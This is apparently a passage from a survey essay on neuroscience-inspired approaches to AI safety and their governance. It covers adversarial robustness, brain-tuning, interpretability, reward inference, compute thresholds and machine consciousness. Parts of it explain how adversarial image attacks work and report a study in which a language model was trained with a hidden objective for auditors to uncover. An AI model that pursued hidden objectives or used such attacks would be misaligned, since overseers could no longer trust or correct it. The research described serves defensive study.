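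The roadmap sorts the proposals by the safety problem they address. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, not just what they literally say. Robustness means behaving well on unexpected inputs, including those an attacker has designed. Assurance means being able to check that a system works as intended. A faithful simulation of a human mind might help with all three.

| Proposal | Safety problem | Main bottleneck |
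|---|---|---|
| Model the senses and copy what makes them reliable | Robustness | Too few recordings of neurons responding to adversarial images |
| Simulate a brain's activity together with a body | All three | Nobody knows whether brain data and a body would steer a system towards safe behaviour |
| Simulate a brain from its wiring and cells | All three | Missing data on wiring, cell physiology and learning rules |
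| Build AI from separate, checkable cognitive parts | All three, especially assurance | Costly data and computing, and a programming language that is hard to build |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Long, clean recordings that add something to behaviour |
| Train AI through stages that mirror evolution | Specification | Nobody has designed and tested the sequence of tasks |
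| Infer the brain's loss and reward functions | Specification | Many functions fit the same data |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Assurance | Many methods suit brains better than AI, or engineers already use them |

Many of the contributors work on the research they recommend, but they are fairly frank about the obstacles. Experiments on working networks have produced results mainly in robust vision, fine-tuning and interpretation.

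### Networks that resemble a visual cortex

An adversarial image is one altered slightly to fool a network. In an example from the roadmap, a network confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after changes too small for a person to see. The attacker calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error, and keeps every change below a limit, ε. Small changes add up because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If a unit gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every number by 0.001 in the right direction changes the unit's output by about 1.5.

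People rarely notice such changes, so several teams have tried to make networks more like a visual cortex. One method trains a network to classify images and also to treat two images as similar when a brain does. If S(i, j) is the similarity of the responses to images i and j, the training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \big(S_{\text{network}}(i,j) - S_{\text{brain}}(i,j)\big)^2$$

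If a mouse's neurons respond to two pictures with a similarity of 0.8 and the network's similarity is 0.3, that pair adds 0.25λ to the loss, so training pushes the network's responses to the two pictures closer together. Other teams trained their networks to predict neurons' responses as a second task, or replaced the first layers with a fixed imitation of the primary visual cortex (V1), including V1's noise. Mineault and colleagues collected the results. The third row uses neurons from the inferotemporal cortex, which helps monkeys recognise objects.

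| Brain data | Method | Test | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | Match similarities | Random noise | 22.5 |
| 102 monkey V1 neurons | Fixed imitation of V1 | Strong attack | 37.1 |
| 188 monkey inferotemporal neurons | Match similarities | Very weak attack | 20.9 |
| 458 monkey V1 neurons | Predict responses | Corrupted images | 9.0 |

Only two of these tests used an attacker. In the inferotemporal experiment, ε was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The usual test on small photographs allows eight steps. On a different set of photographs, with ε at 0.002, the gain fell to 11.1 points. The fixed imitation of V1 was tested against a stronger attack, but noise inside a network can distort the attacker's calculations and make the network look safer than it is, unless the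 attacker averages over many runs.

The gains are also measured against networks with no defence. The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answer for each altered image:

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\ \text{average of}\ \max_{|\text{nudge}|\le\varepsilon} L(\text{image}+\text{nudge})$$

In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with nudges of up to eight brightness steps. People scored around 90%. The brain-data experiments used different images and attacks, so their numbers are not directly comparable with these. The results do show how far the standard defence has got, although the best of these networks took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, according to Mineault and colleagues.

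To compare the methods fairly, a simulation used a robust artificial network in place of the brain as the teacher for student models learning a toy classification task. With the smallest dataset, a student that learned only the teacher's labels got 45% right under attack. Matching the teacher's internal similarities raised this to 62%, while adversarial training alone reached 68%. Combining the two added at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone. That is still useful, because gaining a point through scale alone could take about twice as much computation.

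That estimate is probably too favorable to brain data, because the experimenters could record every unit of the artificial teacher without noise. In a second simulation, using small photographs, enough noise removed the benefit. Real neurons are noisy, so the roadmap suggests training a "digital twin", a network that predicts neurons' responses, and copying its cleaner predictions instead. The roadmap extrapolates that a twin could predict 80% of the predictable variation in a neuron after about 3 hours of recording in monkey V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in V4, an area further along the monkey's visual pathway. But these figures are for ordinary images, and a twin trained on them may itself be easy to fool.

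Individual neurons may also not be robust enough to be worth copying. Chong Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that neurons in the monkey visual system were about as sensitive to adversarial changes as units in adversarially trained networks. If so, the animal's reliability must come partly from how it combines many neurons, and matching individual responses could fail to reproduce it.

Researchers don't fully understand why brain data help networks resist attacks. One idea is that the data encourage a network to rely on coarse patterns instead of fine detail. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) separates this reliance from resistance to attacks in brain-guided networks, so coarse patterns may not be the whole explanation. A network that resists attacks also doesn't necessarily see as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does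 not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The connection is weaker still for language models, because their attackers mostly use cleverly worded requests, and nobody has shown that data from the visual cortex help defend against those.

### Training on brain recordings

Neuroscientists often test whether a language model resembles the brain by playing people a story in a scanner and predicting their brain activity from the model's. They leave the model unchanged and fit only a set of weights w that convert its internal activity h into a prediction for each small region of the brain. Fine-tuning on brain data, or brain-tuning, minimises the same error but allows the model to change too:

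$$L = \sum_{\text{regions}} (y - w \cdot h)^2$$

Suppose a brain region's measured response y is 0.8 and the model's activity h is 0.4. If w is 1, the prediction, w × h, is 0.4 too low. An ordinary comparison can correct this only by raising w to 2. Brain-tuning can also raise h, which changes how the model represents the sentence and may affect how it processes other sentences.

In 2024, Omer Moussa and colleagues tuned three families of speech model using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The tuned models better matched activity in brain regions involved in meaning and relied less on simple features of the sound. They improved consistently at tasks such as recognising speech and identifying types of sentence, without getting worse at recognising speech sounds.

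Extra training on good recordings of stories might help a model even if the brain data were useless. Moussa and colleagues therefore tuned some models on scrambled brain data and others on the same stories without brain data. Models tuned on the real brain data did better than both control groups, which is good evidence that the brain data contained something useful. This does not show that the models became safer, because the safety concern was not about speech recognition.

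The roadmap cites one attempt closer to a safety problem, in which researchers fine-tuned language models on fMRI data from people making moral decisions. They found no benefit. The dataset was small, so the idea could still work with more data, but there has been no positive result so far.

Collecting more brain data would be difficult, partly because scans provide little information per second. Mineault and colleagues estimate that ordinary behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second and speech about 39, while the best fMRI decoding rate in their survey was about 7. At that rate, the 50 hours of scans that one project recorded while people watched the television series *Friends* would provide about 1.25 million bits, compared with 7 million from 50 hours of speech. Electrodes inside the brain reached about 13 bits per second in the survey, but they require surgery.

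Bits are a crude measure of the value of data, since a few bits about whether someone secretly distrusts an answer could be more useful than an hour of small talk. According to the roadmap, the case for brain data is therefore strongest for things that people cannot or will not report, such as intuitions about social situations. But behavioural data is a strong alternative, even for learning how people organise concepts. In one project, people judged which images were most alike. A teacher model learned from their answers and labelled many more images. Vision models trained on those labels performed better on unfamiliar images and learned new categories from fewer examples. A convincing test of brain-tuning would compare it with training on judgements collected from the same people for the same money.

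### Lesions, single units and sparse codes

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its answers, and they have borrowed several methods from neuroscience. The oldest is to study what goes wrong when part of the brain is damaged. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who could say little except "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Engineers can run a similar test on a network by setting some of its units to zero and seeing what it gets wrong.

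In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice damaged a small network that had learned to go from a word's letters to its meaning. It then confused words that looked alike, such as "cat" and "cot", and words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". Some people with reading problems after brain damage make both kinds of error. Damage in almost any one part of the network could produce both, so a single injury, rather than two, could plausibly explain the patients' errors, though similar errors do not prove that the network reads as people do.

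Large language models are harder to study by removing parts of them because they have spare capacity. When researchers remove the part that normally does a job, other parts may do it instead, which makes the removed part look unimportant. Mineault and colleagues note that, for the same reason, deleting units is an unreliable way to remove bad behaviour.

Neuroscientists record from single neurons to find out what each one responds to, and engineers borrowed this idea to study units in artificial networks. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues applied it to units that seemed to detect curves in an image-recognition network. They generated images that excited each unit most, checked which parts of real photographs also excited it, and measured its response to curves drawn at many angles. Finally, they wrote a set of weights by hand that produced similar curve detectors. This last step is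 rarely possible in a brain, and it is much better evidence than the recordings alone.

Many units respond to several unrelated things, however. Estimates of the share of units in language models with a single clear meaning range from 0 to 35%. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had developed a method in 1996 that turned out to help. They wanted to explain why V1 neurons respond to edges, and proposed that the brain describes each image with as few active elements as possible. If x is the input, D a dictionary of patterns and a the strength of each pattern, sparse coding minimises

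$$\lVert x - Da \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate descriptions and the second penalises using many patterns. After training on photographs of nature, the dictionary's patterns resembled the edges that V1 neurons respond to most strongly.

Suppose a language model uses two units to represent three topics: cats as (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and poems as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both cats and poems, so its activity alone is ambiguous. If the two units' activity is (0.7, 0.7), the model may be representing a poem, or a cat and a car at 0.7 each. Both descriptions fit, but sparse coding selects the one with the smaller total strength, which is the poem at 1 rather than the cat and car at 1.4.

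Sparse autoencoders apply this principle to language models, with dictionaries of up to millions of patterns. Anthropic used this method to find its Golden Gate Bridge pattern. The method's practical value for safety is less clear. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team tried to detect harmful requests and found that a simple classifier using the model's raw activity worked better on unfamiliar prompts than one using sparse patterns.

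Methods from AI are also making models of the brain easier to understand. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) describes a study in *Nature* by Benjamin Cowley and colleagues, who recorded neurons in visual area V4 of macaques viewing natural images. They trained large networks that predicted the neurons' responses over 30% better than competing models, then compressed them to about a thousandth of the size. The compact models all began with simple features such as edges and colours, then combined them in different ways to produce each neuron's preference. Some neurons preferred dots, a preference that could help a monkey notice eyes.

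The work shows that a network can be much larger than the computation it has learned. A safety researcher would like to compress the computation behind a language model's decision to deceive someone in the same way. That is much harder, because a V4 model only has to predict how strongly a neuron responds to an image, while deception can take many forms in many situations.

### Could neuroscientists understand a microprocessor?

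In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a system that people already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip in several early home computers, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record from or damage any of its 3,510 transistors.

Removing some transistors stopped only one game. Each of these transistors did a simple job that the other games did not need, but they could be mistaken for "Donkey Kong transistors". Other transistors appeared to be tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but this revealed little about what they did. The standard analyses found real patterns, such as the rhythm of the chip's clock, but did not show how the chip processed information.

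Critics can fairly object to comparing a brain with a chip, because a brain can often work around damage, whereas losing one transistor may crash a chip, and evolution need not have organised a brain as an engineer would. But neuroscientists would still need a way to notice a misleading result in a brain, where nobody knows the right answer.

AI researchers have since built better versions of the test, because they can create networks whose workings they know. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released a program that turns a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers the code. In the same year, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small transformer had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The transformer represented numbers as rotations at a few frequencies. As the explanation predicted,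 removing those frequencies ruined its answers, while removing everything else did no harm.

In a larger test at Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. This is encouraging for assurance, but searching the training data also helped, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

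The problem that Jonas and Kording identified remains. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders found seemingly meaningful patterns in transformers with random weights, and that these patterns scored about as well on an automatic test of interpretability as those from trained transformers. A random network has learned nothing, so a pattern that is easy to describe may reflect the structure of the text rather than what the model does with it. The best safeguard is to test an explanation by using it to predict the effect of a change to the model, as Nanda and colleagues did.

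### Inferring what a brain is trying to achieve

Knowing the brain's reward function would help anyone who wants to give a machine human drives. The roadmap considers whether researchers could infer this function from recordings and behaviour, and also discusses the loss functions that may train different areas of the brain.

To find a loss function, researchers train networks on different tasks and see which network's activity best matches the brain's. But networks trained on different tasks can match it equally well. For example, networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people who spoke only English. Scores on Brain-Score, a set of tests that compares vision models with brain recordings, have barely improved in six years.

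Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and asks which rewards would make it sensible. Suppose an animal walks from room A through room B to a drop of juice worth 1, without discounting. A second reward function gives it the same juice, but adds 2 when it enters B and subtracts 2 when it leaves. Every trip still earns 1 in total, so the animal should behave in exactly the same way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this in 1999. For any function Φ that gives each state a number (with 0 at the end), changing the reward to

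$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

Dopamine recordings might seem to solve this, because they appear to carry the prediction error δ. If researchers knew the animal's values, they could rearrange the temporal-difference formula:

$$r = \delta + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

But they would have to know V independently, and the altered reward changes V as well. Under the first reward function, room B is worth 1 because the juice is still to come. Under the second it is worth −1, because the animal will gain 1 and lose 2. If the juice is missing, the error is 0 − 1 = −1 in the first case and −2 − (−1) = −1 in the second, so even perfect recordings of δ would look the same under both.

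The difference could matter a great deal in a machine. If engineers copied the second reward function into a robot that could stay in room B, the robot would collect 2 points on entering and remain there, because leaving for the juice would reduce its total by 1. The experimenters never saw the difference because their animal always had to leave.

Real behaviour is harder still to interpret, because animals make mistakes. Someone who keeps smoking after deciding to quit may value cigarettes more than health, or may be bad at pursuing health. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what an agent wants and how badly it plans, even if the observer favours simpler explanations. The roadmap adds that rewards have several components, change with bodily needs and shift over a lifetime.

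Better experiments can narrow down the possible reward functions. Letting the animal stop in room B would distinguish between the two above. Researchers can also trace and stimulate the circuits that feed into dopamine neurons, as they have begun to do in songbirds and flies. Human social rewards will be much harder to study, since most of those methods are too invasive for people.

### What could arrive in time?

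Leading developers expect AI to take over much of AI research within a few years. Mineault and colleagues recommended neuroscience projects for the next seven years, and acknowledged that their field moves more slowly than AI. The number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years. The computation used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months, by the estimate they cite, and at that rate would grow 75- to 1,350-fold in 5.2 years.

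Interpretability is most likely to matter for frontier models on that timescale, because researchers can apply it directly to the models now and check the results by experiment. It is unclear how much more it will gain from neuroscience. The roadmap itself suggests that engineers may already have absorbed many of the useful insights.

Brain-tuning could soon produce a useful result if a modest dataset revealed something that ratings miss, such as unspoken distrust. The null result on moral decisions is a reason to run small trials before paying for thousands of hours of scans. More robust vision could help robots and cars, but adversarial training currently improves robustness more than brain data does, and nobody has yet shown a large advantage from combining adversarial training with real brain data.

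The evolutionary curriculum is less likely to succeed. Zador, who wrote that part of the roadmap, illustrates its appeal with a search that requires 20 left-or-right choices. Trying every path could take about a million attempts. Four correct waypoints would divide the search into five stages of 16 paths each, or 80 in all. The saving depends on knowing the waypoints, and only a partial record of those in evolution survives.

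Simulations of human brains and a full account of human rewards will probably come too late for the next few generations of language models. Reward inference could still be ready in time for brain-like AGI if that AGI arrives late in the 5-to-25-year range that Byrnes expects.

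## How should this research be governed?

Research on the brain's algorithms is hard to govern because its dangerous product would be an idea, and someone who worked out how the cortex learns could publish the method and the code. The earlier work would look like ordinary neuroscience, which governments and charities fund because it may help people with Parkinson's disease or addiction. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that progress toward AGI will come through researchers who play with toy models and publish the results online. He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligent system from scratch. He thinks government regulation of such research is so unlikely that even discussing it is a waste of time.

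How this research should be governed depends largely on how much computing power a brain-like machine would need. If it needed a huge data centre, governments' existing rules for language models might cover it too.

### Would a compute threshold catch it?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶. At Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ calculations per second, the twenty years a person takes to grow up come to

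$$20 \times (3.16 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}) \times 10^{15} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{23}$$

This is about one-sixteenth of the European threshold. The ends of Carlsmith's range, 100 times lower and higher, give different answers:

| Calculations per second | Total for twenty years | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 32,000 years | 320,000 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 320 years | 3,200 years |
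| 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 years | 32 years |

At the top of the range, a machine with twenty years of learning would exceed the European threshold but not the American ones.

The computation in the central estimate would also be cheap. Some 520 leading chips from 2022, each running at about that speed, could do twenty years' worth in two weeks. That would cost about $350,000 at $2 an hour per chip, the price implied by the cost estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo. The real cost would be higher, because chips rarely run at full speed and most experiments fail, but many university departments could still afford it. Byrnes guesses that even less would be enough: one gaming chip, and a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, and a thousandth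 of that is 1/4,000 of the European threshold.

However, these figures are for a finished algorithm as efficient as a brain, and first versions are usually less efficient. If the first brain-like machine needed 16 times as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate, it would reach the European threshold. A compute rule might therefore catch the first such machine, which would at least give some warning, but miss the more efficient ones that followed.

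A lower threshold would cover many harmless models. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, took about 7 × 10²³ calculations to train, by the usual rule of six calculations per weight for each token of training text. That is more than the central estimate for a brain, and the model runs on a laptop.

It is also unclear which computation regulators should count. The preamble to the EU Act counts computation that improves a model before deployment, so learning after deployment might not count. If it did, 1,000 copies that pooled what they learned would together pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in about four months. California's threshold also includes integer operations, which brain-like chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 use. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) is about regulating NeuroAI and chips of this kind.

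### The duties of a small laboratory

A small laboratory that discovered the brain's learning algorithm would have few legal duties to the public. The EU AI Act exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research, and it does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market.

A laboratory that released a model might have some duties under the Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. The central estimate would meet the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, but it would first have to know about the model. Byrnes's central guess is that superintelligence will arrive while developers are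 still testing and exploring, before they release anything. If he is right, most of the Act's duties would begin too late.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar scope. Illinois has laws restricting the use of AI in therapy and hiring, but neither concerns research on learning algorithms.

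The laboratory would still need approval for experiments on people or animals, but ethics boards mainly protect the participants. Under American rules for research on people, the boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

### Study the drives first?

Byrnes would rather change the order of discoveries than ban any of them. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that researchers should understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially the circuits behind human social instincts, well before they understand how the cortex learns. (Connectomics is the mapping of connections between neurons, and "x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) If they understood the cortex first, people would have an algorithm capable of AGI and might want to make it compassionate, but they wouldn't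 know how.

He thinks neuroscience is working in the wrong order. By his account, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned, while he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. The cortex may also be easier to understand, because it seems to repeat much the same circuit everywhere. The steering subsystem, by contrast, contains what he describes as a few thousand different groups of neurons, and he estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

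Byrnes wants faster mapping of the hypothalamus, because a map would show innate circuits and help researchers choose which ones to study closely. He argues that a wiring map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned, and only indirectly how it learned.

Knowledge about rewards can be harmful, though. Byrnes says that people can build AGI almost entirely without working out what it should be rewarded for, and that progress on this question usually doesn't help them build it. But in 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI added a reward for novelty to a game-playing program, and it beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that had been extremely hard for earlier programs. Byrnes lists curiosity among the ideas in reward function design, a field he promotes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, though he gives top priority only to ideas that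 would help with alignment. A detailed account of human drives could also help a company build a product that exploits loneliness. Zador and colleagues warn that systems that model emotions or social thinking could manipulate their users. There is therefore a stronger case for studying compassion first than for studying drives in general.

### Keeping results secret

Researchers could also withhold dangerous results, as biologists have tried to do. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to leave out details of how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind the following spring, after the teams had revised their papers, and journals published both.

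Secrecy gains less time when more people are close to the same discovery. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of solving a problem in a given year. If one group succeeds and tells nobody while 19 others keep trying, the chance that at least one of them succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. With three others, it is about 27%. Secrecy therefore helps most with ideas that few people are pursuing.

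Byrnes offers a useful test for deciding whether to publish a result, which is to ask whether building AGI requires it. He complains that safety researchers often publish a result because alignment requires it, without noticing that AGI requires it too. Somebody would have to find such a result before AGI arrived anyway, so publishing it early mainly speeds up AGI. A result that AGI doesn't require might never appear unless a safety researcher produces it, so he thinks safety researchers should focus on those. But applying the test requires a good guess about how people will build AGI.

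When results are published, other scientists can find mistakes in them and doctors can use them. Zador and colleagues argue that every major change of architecture in AI began where scientists were free to explore alternatives, and they want governments to protect that freedom in universities. Byrnes thinks a secretive group with a long lead might use it to test its system carefully, but he expects this to slow the final approach to superintelligence by months at best. He also notes that secrecy would rule out public assessments of the risk and widespread work on alignment. Openness seems the better default for most of neuroscience, because any one paper is very unlikely to contain the missing idea.

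### Decisions by funders

Large projects need outside money, so funders could influence which research happens first without controlling what gets published. In 2012, American agencies began reviewing the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens for possible misuse. Neuroscience funders could review proposals in a similar way and set aside money for studying the circuits behind social instincts. This would work better for wiring maps, which are expensive, than for algorithms, because a researcher who needs only a gaming chip may not need a grant.

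It is unclear how well funders can predict whether a safety project will mostly speed up AI. Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that people have to judge each project on its merits, because almost any published work on alignment has some chance of speeding up AI. The essay's author replies that grantmakers have failed to foresee which safety projects would mostly do so, and that although there are probably good projects to fund, grantmakers can't tell which ones they are.

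A funder could give little weight to an applicant's stated motives. Byrnes says that nearly everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of research describes it in safe-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he believes most of them are sincere. A reviewer would do better to ask what the project would let other people build.

The essay's author would go further and combine an international treaty with professional norms and social stigma to make people afraid to share ideas about AGI. The author concedes this couldn't last forever but thinks it could cause a significant delay. Byrnes considers it extremely unlikely. He points out that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere. The United States also once tried to control the export of encryption algorithms, but this did little to stop their spread, and the government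 lost in court.

### Safety plans for machines that keep learning

Regulators already have a partial model for software that changes after approval. Since 2024, final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration has let makers of AI medical devices submit a plan that describes what may change, how they will test each change and what could go wrong. If the agency approves the plan, makers can introduce those changes without applying again. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn.

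A plan like this suits a scanner that adjusts to a new hospital, because its job stays the same and testers can measure its accuracy. Listing the acceptable changes is much harder for a machine that runs a company and learns new skills every week. Regulators could still require the developer of any such machine, for example, to keep a copy from before each period of learning, repeat a fixed set of tests, and get permission before the machine changes its own reward function. Repeated pauses would cost money, and Byrnes warns that a firm that pauses to inspect its AGI may lose to a more careless competitor. A legal duty would reduce that pressure by applying to both firms, but only if regulators knew about both.

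### Whole brain emulation first?

Some people hope to avoid the problem by copying a whole human brain before anyone builds brain-like AGI. *Digital people could make AI safer* argues, without much confidence, that speeding up emulation so that it arrives before human-level AI would reduce the risk. A faithful copy of a trustworthy person would presumably share that person's values. Copies could work on alignment, or do the jobs that would otherwise tempt companies to build AGI.

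Byrnes likes the idea of developing brain emulation before brain-like AGI but doubts that it is possible. He argues that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already understand it well enough to build brain-like AGI, and somebody probably would. Mapping the complete wiring of a human brain in advance could shorten the delay between brain-like AGI becoming possible and emulation becoming possible. With very good secrecy and some luck, there might then be a few years in which only emulations existed. But the wiring map may not be enough, because a person's memories might also depend on other things, such as gene activity inside neurons.

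The LessWrong essay argues that solving nearly all of the emulation problem would be very good for humanity, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be bad and is the likelier result. For example, someone could take an emulated mouse brain, enlarge its cortex and train it by ordinary machine learning. The result might have some of the brain's abilities without any person's values. Using machine learning to fill gaps in a human emulation would cause a similar problem, because the copy might behave like the original for thirty seconds and then gradually become something else.

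One commenter replies that such leaks hardly matter, since AI companies are improving their systems quickly without emulation. The essay's author reasonably answers that an emulation would be worth building only if it could do something important that those companies' systems couldn't, and that the research behind this ability could leak too. Byrnes agrees with the author about organisations that aim for a complete human emulation, but he still supports mapping projects, partly because he thinks researchers have already measured most of what a map could reveal about how the cortex learns.

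The 2026 memo suggests that this dispute may have little practical effect. It reports that experts expect a human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and generally mean one that runs for only a few seconds. It also estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even if that hardware ran the emulation at five times human speed, each second of human thought would take at least 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or 2,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain. Governments could therefore find emulations by looking for data centres, but this might not work for brain-like AGI.

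The memo also gives reasons to doubt that a copy would stay trustworthy. Drugs and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel, and a copy with slightly wrong learning rules might change in similar ways. Putting emulation first therefore makes sense mainly if something else delays AGI for decades.

### What the field asks for, and the calls to slow down

Researchers in NeuroAI have asked for ethical oversight but not for limits on what they study. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024) reports on a two-day meeting that drew 193 people in person and 1,749 online. It calls for ethical frameworks that develop alongside the technology and protect people's privacy, agency and identity. It also calls for common data standards and more cooperation between agencies.

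Zador and colleagues say more about safety. They acknowledge that systems that learn continually pose new problems for certification and regulation. They want the researchers who build these systems to set norms now, while the field is small, and to work with policymakers. They also ask for cheaper access to chips, shared data and more support for alternatives to language models. These requests make sense for people who want the field to succeed, but they would also help the kind of research that worries Byrnes most.

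The measures proposed in 2026 to slow AI development would mostly not cover this work. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI would not see what a university group was doing. An agreement between companies or governments could cover that group only if it applied to kinds of research as well as large training runs.

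Slowing only language models might help rival approaches to AI. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that researchers working on alternatives can tell campaigners against language models that the two groups are on the same side. But the leading companies would be well placed to scale up a promising new algorithm, so evaluators there might notice when one of them adopted it.

### People who supply the data

Researchers who train AI on brain recordings also have duties to the people they record. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to treat neural data as sensitive and to ensure that people give free and informed consent. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on national laws. California and Colorado added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but those laws mainly cover businesses that deal with consumers.

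Removing the name from a brain recording may not make it anonymous. In 2015, Emily Finn and colleagues compared resting brain scans of 126 people taken on different days, and correctly matched a person's two scans more than 90% of the time. Recordings can also reveal some of what a person is thinking. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues trained a program on 16 hours of fMRI scans from each volunteer so that it could recover the gist of stories the volunteer heard or imagined. It worked poorly on people it hadn't been trained on, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something else. These limits mean that secret mind-reading is not a present danger, but future methods may extract more from a stored recording than its donor expected.

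Consent is also hard to withdraw. A laboratory can delete a donor's scans, but a model trained on them keeps what it learned, and the surest way to remove that is to retrain the model without them. Consent forms should therefore explain whether the recordings may be used to train AI and what will happen to the model if the donor withdraws. The stakes are far higher for emulation. Scanning would destroy the brain, so donors would have to decide in advance what others could do with a copy that might remember being them.

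### The interests of the machines

A machine that works like a brain might be able to suffer. Having a reward function doesn't show that it can, since animals can want a reward without liking it, and a machine might pursue a reward without feeling anything.

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues proposed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness. They assumed that running the right computations is enough to make a system conscious, whether in neurons or in silicon. They drew 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and treated systems with more of them as better candidates.

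Global workspace theory, for example, holds that many specialised processes compete for a place in a small shared store, and that whatever gets in becomes available to all the others. The researchers drew four indicators from it: specialised parts that work in parallel, a store with limited capacity, broadcasting from the store to every part, and attention that depends on the system's current state. They concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

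In 2026, researchers reported structure resembling a workspace in language models. That would be relevant evidence, but such a structure could meet some of one theory's indicators without meeting the rest. A stronger test would check whether the structure has limited capacity and whether blocking it stops the model's other parts from sharing information. Experiments like these are more useful than asking the model whether it has feelings, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings even if it has none.

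Brain-inspired designs could meet several indicators of consciousness at once. Zador and colleagues recommend feedback connections, prediction, flexible learning and bodies, all of which resemble indicators. But the indicators are based on the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which may be wrong. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case even a perfect emulation might feel nothing.

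Some proposed rules try to allow for this uncertainty. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed milder principles in 2025. They argue that a laboratory should build systems that might be conscious only if doing so would contribute significantly to understanding AI consciousness or preventing suffering, and only with safeguards against suffering. They also say it should move in stages, avoid overconfident claims, and share its knowledge except where that could help irresponsible people create and mistreat conscious machines.

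The milder rules seem better suited to present knowledge. A ban on every system with some chance of consciousness could stop much useful work, while proceeding in careful stages and making modest claims would hinder it little. However, both sets of rules focus on research into consciousness, and a laboratory could create a conscious machine while trying to build something else. Zador and colleagues want robots to have the equivalent of a pain response, so that they pull away from damage. A simple withdrawal reflex would probably be harmless, but Byrnes's proposal for machine compassion is harder to judge because it might require giving the machine something like pain.
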